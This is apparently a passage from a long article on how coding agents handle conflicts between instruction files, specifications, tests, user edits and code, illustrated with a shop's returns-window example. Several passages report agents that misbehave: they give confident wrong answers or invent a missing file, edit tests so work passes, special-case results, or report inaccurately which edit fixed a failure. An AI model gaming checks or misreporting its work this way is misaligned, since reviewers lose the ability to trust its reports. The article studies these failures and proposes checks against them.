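Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, that agents follow a written engineering standard when it contradicts working code, but they did not determine why. In their projects, for example, the standard required the agent to store money in whole cents, while the code divided it into fractions. Tasks arrived one at a time, so the agent couldn't plan for the whole set. In all 39 trials, across two agent programs, the agent followed the standard on every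 disputed choice.

The agents might have chosen whole cents anyway, because it is the better practice. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore reversed the projects, so that the standard required the worse practice and the code used the better one. The agents still followed the standard, dividing money into fractions and recording times without a time zone. Mohammadi and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but such a one-sided result is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest the agents may have followed the standard because of its authority, because it is prose, or because of the order in which they read the two sources.

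The sentence Xu and Wu added reversed the outcome, even though the stale line was still prose and still reached the model before the code did. Being written in prose and read first therefore doesn't determine the outcome on its own, but it may help explain what agents do when they have no precedence rule.

In another comparison, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 10 trials per condition to measure how often agents wrote the better form when the code already used it.

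| What the agent had besides the code | Choices that used the better form |
| --- | --- |
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard | 33% |
| A standard that demanded the worse form | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place, but deletion fixed only a third of the choices here. Without a written rule, the agents often failed to copy the convention in the existing code, so a team that cares about a convention should correct the standard rather than just delete it.

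### Rules and descriptions

An instruction file can contain both rules and descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, which still applies even if developers have often skipped the tests. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, and it needs correcting if the code now uses logging.

Xu and Wu point out that instruction files often phrase descriptions as commands. A developer who sees print throughout the project may write "Use print() for progress messages". When the team later switches to logging, the sentence still reads like a rule. Xu and Wu suggest training models to check descriptions against the code and to follow rules.

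But the developer may have written "Use print()" because the team had decided to stop using logging. An agent that checks the line against the code finds the same mismatch either way.

The project's version history can help. If the developer wrote the line when every module used print, and later commits replaced print with logging, the line is probably an old description. If every module already used logging when the developer added the line, it can't have been an accurate description, so it is more likely a new rule.

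Developers can also make clear in the instruction file whether a line describes the code or sets a rule. "Progress messages currently use print" is easy to recognise as a description. "New code must use print, because our log server drops messages" is a rule, and it gives a reason that an agent or a person can check.

### When agents don't follow the file

Agents don't always obey the rules in instruction files. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, measured how well agents complied with these rules on 300 tasks from 12 real Python projects. Compliance was 67.0% when agents had the file in their prompt, and 50.3% when a language model also reviewed the work and gave feedback.

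Sharma's own system raised compliance to 88.3%. It turns the written rules into programs that check the agent's work. If a file forbids a certain command, for example, the system blocks the command and displays the rule the agent broke. Other checks look for forbidden patterns in the code or files in the wrong place. The agent can correct its work before it finishes.

Sharma gives several reasons why agents break clear rules. In a long prompt, an agent may give a rule too little attention. It may also copy a pattern from nearby code even though the instruction file forbids it, which is the opposite of what Xu and Wu observed. The support for this second reason is weaker. Sharma cites earlier research on how models weigh nearby text, and illustrates the problem with exploratory conversations about VS Code's instruction file rather than a controlled test.

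The 67.0% doesn't directly contradict the 90.1%, because the two studies measured different things. Sharma measured compliance with many kinds of rules, including which commands to run and where to put files. The code needn't have contradicted any of these rules, so an agent could break one by forgetting to run a command, without preferring the code to the rule. Xu and Wu measured only choices where the file and the code disagreed, in small projects. The agents may also have differed in ability, since Sharma's study came out seven months earlier.

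A developer therefore can't rely on the instruction file to control an agent. The agent may miss a current rule in a long file and still follow an outdated one. Sharma's checks don't distinguish current rules from outdated ones either. If a team had turned "Use print()" into an automatic check and then switched to logging, the check would reject correct code until somebody removed it.

### Half-finished migrations

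In all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects, the instruction file was outdated, so following the code was always right. The 91.4% therefore doesn't measure how well the sentence would work when the code is outdated.

During a migration, the code is often what's out of date. Suppose the shop's developers are replacing print with logging. They have added "Use logging for progress messages" to the instruction file, but 37 of the project's 40 modules still use print. An agent that gives existing code precedence would probably use print in the next feature, so the developers would have another module to convert.

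| Situation | If the agent follows the file | If the agent follows the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team has switched to logging, but the file still asks for print | It writes print, which is outdated | It writes logging, which is current |
| The team has decided on logging, but most modules still use print | It writes logging, which is current | It writes print, which is outdated |

Which policy is right depends on why the file and the code disagree. A team that rarely updates its instruction file has reason to favour the code, while one halfway through a planned migration has reason to favour the file. The report required by Xu and Wu's sentence limits the harm only if somebody reads it before work starts on the next feature.

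During a migration, "existing code" may also contain both the old and the new convention. An agent could get different answers depending on whether it follows most modules, the module it is editing or the most recently changed ones. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a migration rule and an old implementation can contain different versions of the same fact, and that nothing in the files marks which version is current.

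A better instruction describes the state of the migration. The shop's file could read, "Since 1 June, new code uses logging. Older modules still use print. Leave them alone unless the task is to convert them." This makes clear what the agent should write and prevents it from rewriting 37 modules while adding a small feature. The developers have to delete the second and third sentences when they finish the migration.

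Without such a note, the agent doesn't know what the team has decided and can't find out by reading more code. Mohammadi and colleagues tested how agents handle missing information by removing eight values that the agents needed for a task and couldn't find any other way. In all eight runs, Claude Code with an Opus model reported that it was blocked. With a Haiku model, it did so in one run and invented a missing file in three. Codex CLI with GPT-5 never reported a problem and gave a confident wrong answer every time. Many agents might similarly guess the state of a migration.

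### When a user edits the code during a task

A user can also create a conflict by editing the code while the agent is working. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found user edits in 59.0% of sessions in a collection of real work with coding agents. They then tested how agents handle an edit that conflicts with the task.

The study used 200 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers had three models attempt each task, then looked for code that all three had read or changed. A separate agent wrote a small, plausible edit near that code, changing seven lines on average. Each edit had to meet three conditions: it did not solve the task on its own, the correct fix solved the task without it, and the two together failed.

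In an invented example from the shop, the task is to accept returns up to and including day 60, and the correct fix is to change 20 to 60. The user's edit changes "no more than" to "less than".

| Version of the code | Accepts a return if the day is | Return on day 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | No more than 20 | Refused |
| With the user's edit only | Less than 20 | Refused |
| With the correct fix only | No more than 60 | Accepted |
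| With both | Less than 60 | Refused |

In the experiment, a program waited until the agent reached the relevant code, then applied the edit and sent a message in the user's name. It could do this up to three times, restoring the edit if the agent had removed it. The agent had to notice that the edit conflicted with the task and repair the code anyway.

The edits lowered the share of tasks solved for all nine models, by 7.7 percentage points on average. The table shows five of them.

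| Model | Solved without edits | Solved with edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

Tan and colleagues examined the runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without edits. In 63.3% of these, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with something incorrect, and in 11.6% it had resolved only part of the conflict. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures and replaced it incorrectly more often than it kept it. Removing the edit is only part of the repair. In the shop example, an agent might restore "no more than" and forget to check that a return on day 60 now works.

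The conflict seems to affect results more than the interruption does. Small edits that fitted the task changed the average result of seven models by 0.1 points, while conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points. In another test with four models, the user's messages alone had little consistent effect. Conflicting edits without a message lowered the results of all four models, by between 1.0 and 9.5 points, and adding a message to the edits didn't reliably improve the results.

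Models may not always put instructions above tool output. In these tests, the task description was an instruction and agents could see an unannounced edit only through their tools, yet some kept the edit and failed the task. They may not have noticed that the code had changed or that it conflicted with the task, in which case they weren't choosing between the two. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost less on these tasks, but they lost 10 and 8 points, respectively, on 25 longer tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE.

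SWE-Touch counts keeping the user's edit as a mistake because its tests treat the original task as correct throughout. But a real user's edit may reflect a newer decision. If the shop's product owner changes "no more than" to "less than", the managers may have decided to end the window a day earlier. A user who restores an edit after the agent removes it appears to mean it, and in the experiment the program could restore it up to twice. Repeated edits can't explain all of the losses, though, because MiniMax M2.7 lost 12 points in the further test whether the program applied the edit once or up to three times.

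Deferring to the user is not always safe, and neither is overruling them. But the user is evidently at the keyboard, so the agent can easily ask whether the edit was a mistake or a change of policy.

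## Changing a specification or test properly, and checking the change

Sometimes the user answers that the policy has changed and the specification or test is out of date. The agent then has to edit a file that other people use to judge its work. A developer who finds that edit later will want to know why the agent made it, who agreed to it, and whether anything else should have changed too.

### Grounds for an amendment

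A failing test isn't a reason to change what the test requires. There are three better grounds, and the shop's document could need changing on any of them:

- The requirement changed. The managers shortened the returns window to 20 days in June, so the document's 60 was right in March and is now out of date.
- The document recorded the requirement wrongly. The managers decided on 30 days in March, and the product owner typed 60.
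- Other people now depend on what the software actually does, even though nobody chose it.

The first ground requires evidence of a decision made after the document was written, and the second requires evidence of one made before or at the same time. The third requires evidence of who would be harmed if the software changed.

### Correcting a record without changing the decision

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes technical standards for the internet in documents called RFCs. It publishes a new RFC to change what an existing one requires, and keeps a public list of errata for mistakes in the text. The IETF's steering group, IESG (2021), set out how to sort reported errata in *IESG Processing of RFC Errata for the IETF Stream*. An erratum must have been an error when the RFC was published. New information, new ideas and disagreement with the content don't qualify.

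| IESG category | What belongs in it | A case from the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | Typing errors, and technical errors with a clear correction that fits the original intent | The minutes of the March meeting have 30 days, and the document has 60 |
| Hold for Document Update | Improvements in style, and clear errors whose correction needs more discussion | The document has 600 days, and nobody can establish what the managers intended |
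| Rejected | Invalid reports, and changes to what people agreed | The managers shortened the window in June |

A rejected report may still contain a good idea, but its author has to propose it as a new decision. A new decision has a start date, so if the shop's managers shortened the return window on 1 June, somebody who bought shoes in May still has 60 days to return them. A correction has no start date, because the managers never chose 60 days.

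In *Updated IESG Statement*, Hinden (2021), an IETF participant, noticed a gap in these categories. A report usually contains both a problem and a proposed fix, and sometimes the problem is real but the fix is wrong. Marking the report "Verified" would then recommend a bad fix. An agent may likewise report correctly that the shop's 60 is out of date but be wrong to replace it with 20, if the managers chose 25 and the developer mistyped it. Whoever approves the edit should therefore check the new number as well as the case against the old one.

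### When other people depend on the actual behaviour

HTML, the language of web pages, was once officially an application of SGML, an older framework for defining such languages. Few browsers, if any, ever read pages as SGML. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online book about HTML, only validators (programs that check pages for errors) did so strictly. Validators and browsers therefore interpreted the same page differently, and the standard eventually dropped SGML.

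Browser makers had a practical reason to want a standard that matched existing browsers. They were spending a lot of time and money working out how rival browsers' features behaved so that they could copy them (van Kesteren, 2007). One of these features was Internet Explorer's innerHTML, which lets a program read or replace part of a page. HTML5 then defined it.

WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, has also had to undo changes that were incompatible with existing pages. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) gives an example. In 2007, the standard's editors added an extra line break to the rules for writing out blocks of preformatted text as text. Opera's browser engine adopted the change in 2012. Firefox's engine adopted it in 2016, but its developers found that the change broke existing web pages, and it was abandoned.

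A standard still shouldn't record whatever the software does. If four browsers produce four outputs from the same input, van Kesteren (2014) says, the standard specifies one and the other browsers have to change. *Statement regarding the URL Standard* (van Kesteren, 2015) gives the aim as "to reflect where all implementations will converge". Neither a description of today's browsers nor an ideal incompatible with existing pages would achieve that.

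The shop has only one program, so it has no different implementations to bring into agreement, but people can still come to rely on a mistake. Markus Eisele, who writes about Java and coding agents, argues in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* that a mistake can become a contract if the software has behaved the same way for three years. He also warns that an agent that treats all existing code as a specification will reproduce an old system's defects when rewriting it. He recommends preserving the business rules, removing confirmed defects, and investigating behaviour that seems to be in use but has no clear owner.

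An agent that gives this reason should name who depends on the behaviour and how. Suppose the shop's 20 was a typing error, and a courier has since planned its collections around it. That is a reason to warn the courier before restoring the 60, but hardly a reason to keep a returns policy that nobody chose. Suppose instead that the code has accepted returns without a receipt for three years, and the shop's business customers no longer keep receipts. The product owner might sensibly change the document to allow those returns. In both cases the product owner has to decide, because the agent can only supply the evidence.

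### How well agents update tests after a code change

Once somebody has approved a change to the code, the tests may need to change too. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, measured how well agents find and update those tests. From 10 open-source Java projects, they collected 314 commits in which developers had changed both code and tests. They gave each agent the project with the new code and the old tests, and compared its edits with the developers'.

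They distinguished three ways in which a code change can affect tests:

- A breaking test fails on the new code, and the developers changed it.
- A stale test still passes, but the developers changed it because it no longer properly checked the new behaviour.
- A missing test is one that the developers added for behaviour that no test covered.

One commit can do all three. In jsoup, a library that reads and writes HTML, developers changed when certain elements start on a new line. Three tests failed because they checked for the old layout. A fourth passed whatever the layout was, because it removed all line breaks before comparing its results. The developers made it compare the actual layout and added a fifth test for the new rule.

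Shang and colleagues ran seven combinations of agent program and model from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 Codex. The agents could edit tests and build settings but not the program's code. In the table, precision is the share of an agent's test edits that matched the developers' choice of what to edit, and recall is the share of the developers' test edits that the agent also made. F1 combines the two. The figures are averages over the seven combinations.

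| Kind of test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking | 53.4% | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Stale | 31.1% | 42.2% | 35.8% |
| Missing | 63.5% | 45.3% | 52.9% |

Overall F1 ranged from 45.7% to 49.4%, so the choice of agent or model made little difference. The scores for missing tests aren't strictly comparable with the others, because an agent only had to add a missing test to the right file, whereas for existing tests it had to pick the same test as the developers.

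The agents mostly ran the tests, repaired what failed, and stopped when everything passed. This process can't find stale tests, because they still pass. The agents had been told that passing tests weren't enough and advised to measure how much of the changed code the tests ran. In the jsoup task, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode all repaired the three failing tests but left the stale one unchanged. Codex CLI also added a test, but it covered only one of the three situations in the developers' version.

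When the agents found a stale test, they usually updated it reasonably well, because it often needed only a small change to what it compared. A simple program was better at finding candidates. It listed every test that used a changed class and called a changed method. This caught 59.1% of the stale tests, but the developers had changed only about 2% of the tests it listed. A developer could use a program like this to make the list and have an agent go through it.

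The agents also edited too many tests, changing about 3.6 on average when the developers had changed only one. Some of the extra edits may have been useful, since the scoring counts only the developers' choices as right. But each unnecessary edit could weaken a requirement without anyone noticing.

The study shows that agents often do an incomplete job after somebody else has chosen which side to edit. The agents weren't allowed to change the code, so the study didn't test whether they would have chosen the right side themselves.

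### A change that stopped at the design

A change to a specification can also fail to reach the tests. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Eisele (2026) describes a shopping cart project he built with IBM Bob, a coding agent. He changed a period in the design from 30 to 90 days, but the code still used 30 and the old tests still passed. Every requirement's identifier was linked to its tests, but the new decision "hadn't reached the assertions", the lines that compare the program's result with the expected one.

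The shop was luckier, because its test and its code had different numbers, so a tool reported a failure. In Eisele's project, the tests and the code agreed and only the design differed, so an agent that waits for a failure would never have found the conflict. If the change to 90 days had been an approved policy, customers would have kept getting 30 days while every report showed no problems.

A link between a requirement and a test shows only that somebody once connected them. It would be more useful if it also recorded which version of the requirement the test's author had read. If the requirement then changed from 30 days to 90, a program could list every test and code file still linked to the older version. Searching the project for "30" would find some of them, but would miss a test that contains "one month" or a constant of 2,592,000 seconds.

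### An amendment procedure

The following procedure applies to changes in what the shop requires. A spelling correction doesn't need it.

1. **Make the amendment a separate change.** The commit that changes the requirement shouldn't also repair code or tidy other files. A reviewer can easily miss a 60 that becomes a 20 among 400 other changed lines. The shop can also undo a separate commit without losing unrelated work.
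2. **State the ground and the evidence.** "Update returns window" tells a later reader nothing. "The managers shortened the window to 20 days for purchases from 1 June; the product owner confirmed this on 9 September" gives the ground, the start date and somebody to ask.
3. **Get approval from somebody other than the agent.** For the returns window, this is the product owner. The approver should see the old text, the new text and the evidence together.
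4. **Update everything that depends on the amended artifact, in order.** If the shop has an orientation model, its arrows give the order. Otherwise, the agent starts with the amended document, then updates the tests, then the code, and finally reruns any scripts that generate files from the code.

WHATWG follows a similar procedure for changes to its standards that affect browsers. According to its contributor guide, such a change must have support from browser makers and should come with tests, and somebody else should review it. The contributor must also report a bug for each browser that fails the new tests. The guide asks for a detailed commit message because people later need to know the reason for a decision, which "happens a lot more than you might imagine".

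Everyone who has to act on the decision learns of it through the bug reports, a step that was missing from Eisele's cart project. Contributors told WHATWG that browser makers could take years to pick up a change or object to it before this rule existed.

WHATWG's editors may correct obvious mistakes without discussion, for example by restoring an accidentally deleted step. But if browsers disagree about the behaviour, even a correction that feels obvious has to go through the full process. The shop could use the same test for its agents. An agent could correct the typo "60 dyas" on its own, but it would need approval if the code and the document had different numbers, however obvious the answer looked.

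A shop whose agents can't edit tests can still use this procedure, with the agent proposing the new text and a person applying it.

### Running old and new tests against old and new code

After an ordinary repair, a developer runs the new tests on the new code and sees them pass, but this doesn't show which edit made them pass. To find out, the developer can run both the old and new tests on both the old and new code, for a total of four runs.

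Suppose the old test failed on the old code, and the new test passes on the new code. Running the old test on the new code and the new test on the old code shows whether the failure was removed by changing the test, the code or both. In the shop's case, the old test fails on the old code because the test expects 60 and the code has 20.

| Old test on new code | New test on old code | What it shows | Example |
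| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Fails | The code edit removed the failure, and the test still detects the old behaviour | The code changes to 60, and the test stays at 60 |
| Fails | Passes | The test edit alone removed the failure | The test changes to 20, and the code stays at 20 |
| Passes | Passes | Either edit alone would have removed the failure, and the new test no longer detects the old behaviour | The code changes to 60, and the test now accepts any number above zero |
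| Fails | Fails | Neither edit would have been enough alone | The code and the test both change to 30 |

The third result is easy to miss without the check, because the code is now right and the developer has little reason to look at the test. But if somebody later sets the constant back to 20, no test will fail, so the developer should restore the old test.

The fourth result is normal if the product owner has just chosen 30 days. An agent that misread the requirement and changed both files accordingly would produce the same result.

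The two runs whose results the table assumes are informative too. If the new test fails on the new code, the repair isn't finished. If the old test passes on the old code, there was no failure to fix, but there may still have been a reason for the change. For example, if somebody had carried Eisele's 90 days through properly, the old tests would have passed on the old code and failed on the new code, and the new tests would have done the reverse.

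Developers should compare these results test by test. If they compare whole files, one test that fails for an unrelated reason makes its file count as a failure in all four runs, which hides the results of the other tests. A new test may also be unable to run on the old code because it calls a function that didn't exist yet. This error gives no information about how the old code behaved.

The check can help after an agent edits a stale test. In the jsoup project, the test that ignored line breaks would have passed on both the old and the new code. Now that the developers have made it compare the layout, it should fail on the old code. If an agent claims to have updated a test for a new behaviour but the test still passes on the old code, it probably doesn't check that behaviour.

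But the check can't show whether anyone was entitled to make the change. A new test can be expected to pass on old code whether the managers really did choose 20 days or an agent just edited the test to stop it failing. The developer can, however, compare the result with the agent's report. If the agent reports that it fixed the code, but the test edit alone removed the failure, the report is wrong.

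The check also misses special-casing, because the old test passes on the new code just as it would after a real fix. To catch it, the developer needs tests with other days that the agent hasn't seen. In Eisele's cart project, where nobody had changed the tests or the code, all four runs would have passed, because none of them uses the design.

### When one agent writes both the tests and the code

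Suppose the shop's document allows returns for 60 days after purchase, but an agent misreads this as 60 days after delivery. It changes the code to match and writes a test that requires the shop to accept a coat bought on 1 March, delivered on 4 March and returned on 2 May. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so the change looks correct. But 2 May is 62 days after the purchase, so the shop should refuse the return.

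*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the software company Thoughtworks, describes an experiment that produced several mistakes of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small programs, some of them by test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes each test before the code that should pass it. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the results. One program, which turned raw data into a report, added the number of employees to a total in dollars, and Sonnet had also written a test that required this wrong total. In other programs, the code meant to check the report rebuilt it with the same functions, so any mistake would appear in both copies.

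The program with the wrong total had 34 tests, which ran 99% of its lines. They also caught 77.3% of the faults in a mutation test, where a tool makes small changes to the code and counts how many cause a test to fail. Mutation testing is good at finding weak tests, but it treats the existing code as correct. If the tool had happened to correct the dollar total, the test would have failed, and the tool would have counted the correction as a caught fault.

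Writing the tests first made no clear difference in this small experiment. People who use TDD watch each new test fail before they write the code, to make sure it can fail. The article points out that this proves little when nobody checks why the test failed. An agent can write a test that fails because of a misspelt function name, correct the spelling later, and appear to have followed the method.

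Agents also often decide that their own tests are wrong. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, Zilberfeld (2026) describes a single build in which an agent declared a test wrong and rewrote it on seven occasions. He learned of one of these cases only by asking Claude to search the logs. The agent was right in that case, because the test was meant to reproduce a fault that appears when two operations overlap but had never made them overlap.

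Tests written by a second agent aren't independent if that agent works from what the first one wrote. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) says the second agent treats the first one's output as established fact, so competent later work hides a small misreading. In the shop, a second agent that received the summary "accept returns for 60 days after delivery" would write the same wrong test. It would be more likely to write the right one if it had the product owner's original sentence and couldn't see the first agent's code. Two agents running on the same model could still misread the sentence in the same way.

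Generated tests can still be useful. Eisele cites SWT-Bench, a study in which filtering an agent's proposed fixes with generated tests doubled the precision of those that remained. For changes that involve money, security or regulated data, he recommends that the agent writing the code not be the only source of its requirements and tests.

A person can provide an independent check without reading every test. The Thoughtworks article describes a method in which a small program shows a person easy-to-read examples of what the software does. The person approves the correct ones and freezes them. If a later change alters a frozen example's result, a person has to approve it again. The shop's product owner might freeze "bought 1 March, returned 30 April: accepted" and "bought 1 March, returned 1 May: refused". Those two lines would have exposed the agent that counted from delivery, provided the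 product owner noticed that the delivery date made no difference.

### The returns window when the code is at fault

In September, a coding agent gets the request "Fix the failing test" for the shop's four original files. The agent reruns the test and gets the same failure. No later commit has changed the constant, and the document clearly covers the point, so the conflict is real.

The agent then looks for the reason for the June commit. In the team's chat, it finds a message the developer wrote that afternoon: "Returns window is at 20 so I can test the reminder emails. Will put it back tonight." The agent finds no later decision about the window and nothing that depends on the 20 except the help page.

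None of the grounds for an amendment applies, so the agent doesn't change the document or the existing test. It sets the constant to 60, reruns the script for the help page and adds two tests. Another developer reviews this as an ordinary bug fix.

| Test | Old code (20 days) | New code (60 days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing: the window is 60 days | Fails | Passes |
| Added: accept a return on day 45 | Fails | Passes |
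| Added: refuse a return on day 61 | Passes | Passes |

The last test passes on the old code because a 20-day window also excludes day 61. The test gives no evidence about this repair, but it will fail if somebody later makes the window too long.

Correcting the files doesn't help the customers whom the shop turned away over the summer. The agent lists the returns refused between days 21 and 60 and gives the list to the product owner, who decides whether to contact those customers.

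### The returns window when the document is out of date

Now suppose the agent starts with the same files, the same request and the same failure, but finds no message about the June commit. The product owner is at work, so the agent asks:

> The requirements document has specified a 60-day returns window since March. In June a developer set it to 20 days in the code and gave no reason. Customers now get 20 days. Did somebody change the policy? If so, what is the new window, and from what date?

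The question doesn't suggest that 20 is right, so the product owner has to look up the answer. The managers confirm that they chose 20 days for purchases from 1 June.

The document should change because the requirement changed. This isn't a correction, since 60 days was the policy in March. The agent proposes a commit that changes only the document, citing the managers' decision as the reason, and the product owner approves it.

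The start date also shows a fault in the code, which applied the constant to every purchase. In June and July, the shop may have refused returns from customers who bought something in May and were still entitled to 60 days. The last of those windows closed on 30 July, so by September the code needs no special rule for them, but the product owner still needs a list of any refused returns.

Next, the agent changes the test from 60 to 20. It also searches for stale tests that still pass, and finds one that checks that a return on day 61 is refused. Day 61 used to be the first day after the window closed, but is now far from the limit. The agent replaces this test with two tests at the new limit. The code doesn't change, so the four runs reduce to two.

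| Test | Code (20 days, unchanged) |
| --- | --- |
| Old: the window is 60 days | Fails |
| Old: refuse a return on day 61 | Passes |
| New: the window is 20 days | Passes |
| New: accept a return on day 20 | Passes |
| New: refuse a return on day 21 | Passes |

The test edits alone removed the failure. A reviewer who sees this result should look for an approved amendment, and here there is one. Finally, the agent reruns the script for the help page, which still has 20, and closes the record.

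| Entry in the record | Code at fault | Document out of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | The developer's chat message from June | The managers' answer in September |
| Ground for amendment | None | The requirement changed on 1 June |
| Approval | A developer reviewed the bug fix | The product owner approved the new requirement |
| Edits, in order | Constant, help page, two added tests | Document, tests |
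| What removed the failure | The code edit | The test edit |
| Final window | 60 days | 20 days for purchases from 1 June |
| Passed to the product owner | Returns refused on days 21 to 60 since June | Returns refused on days 21 to 60 for purchases before June |
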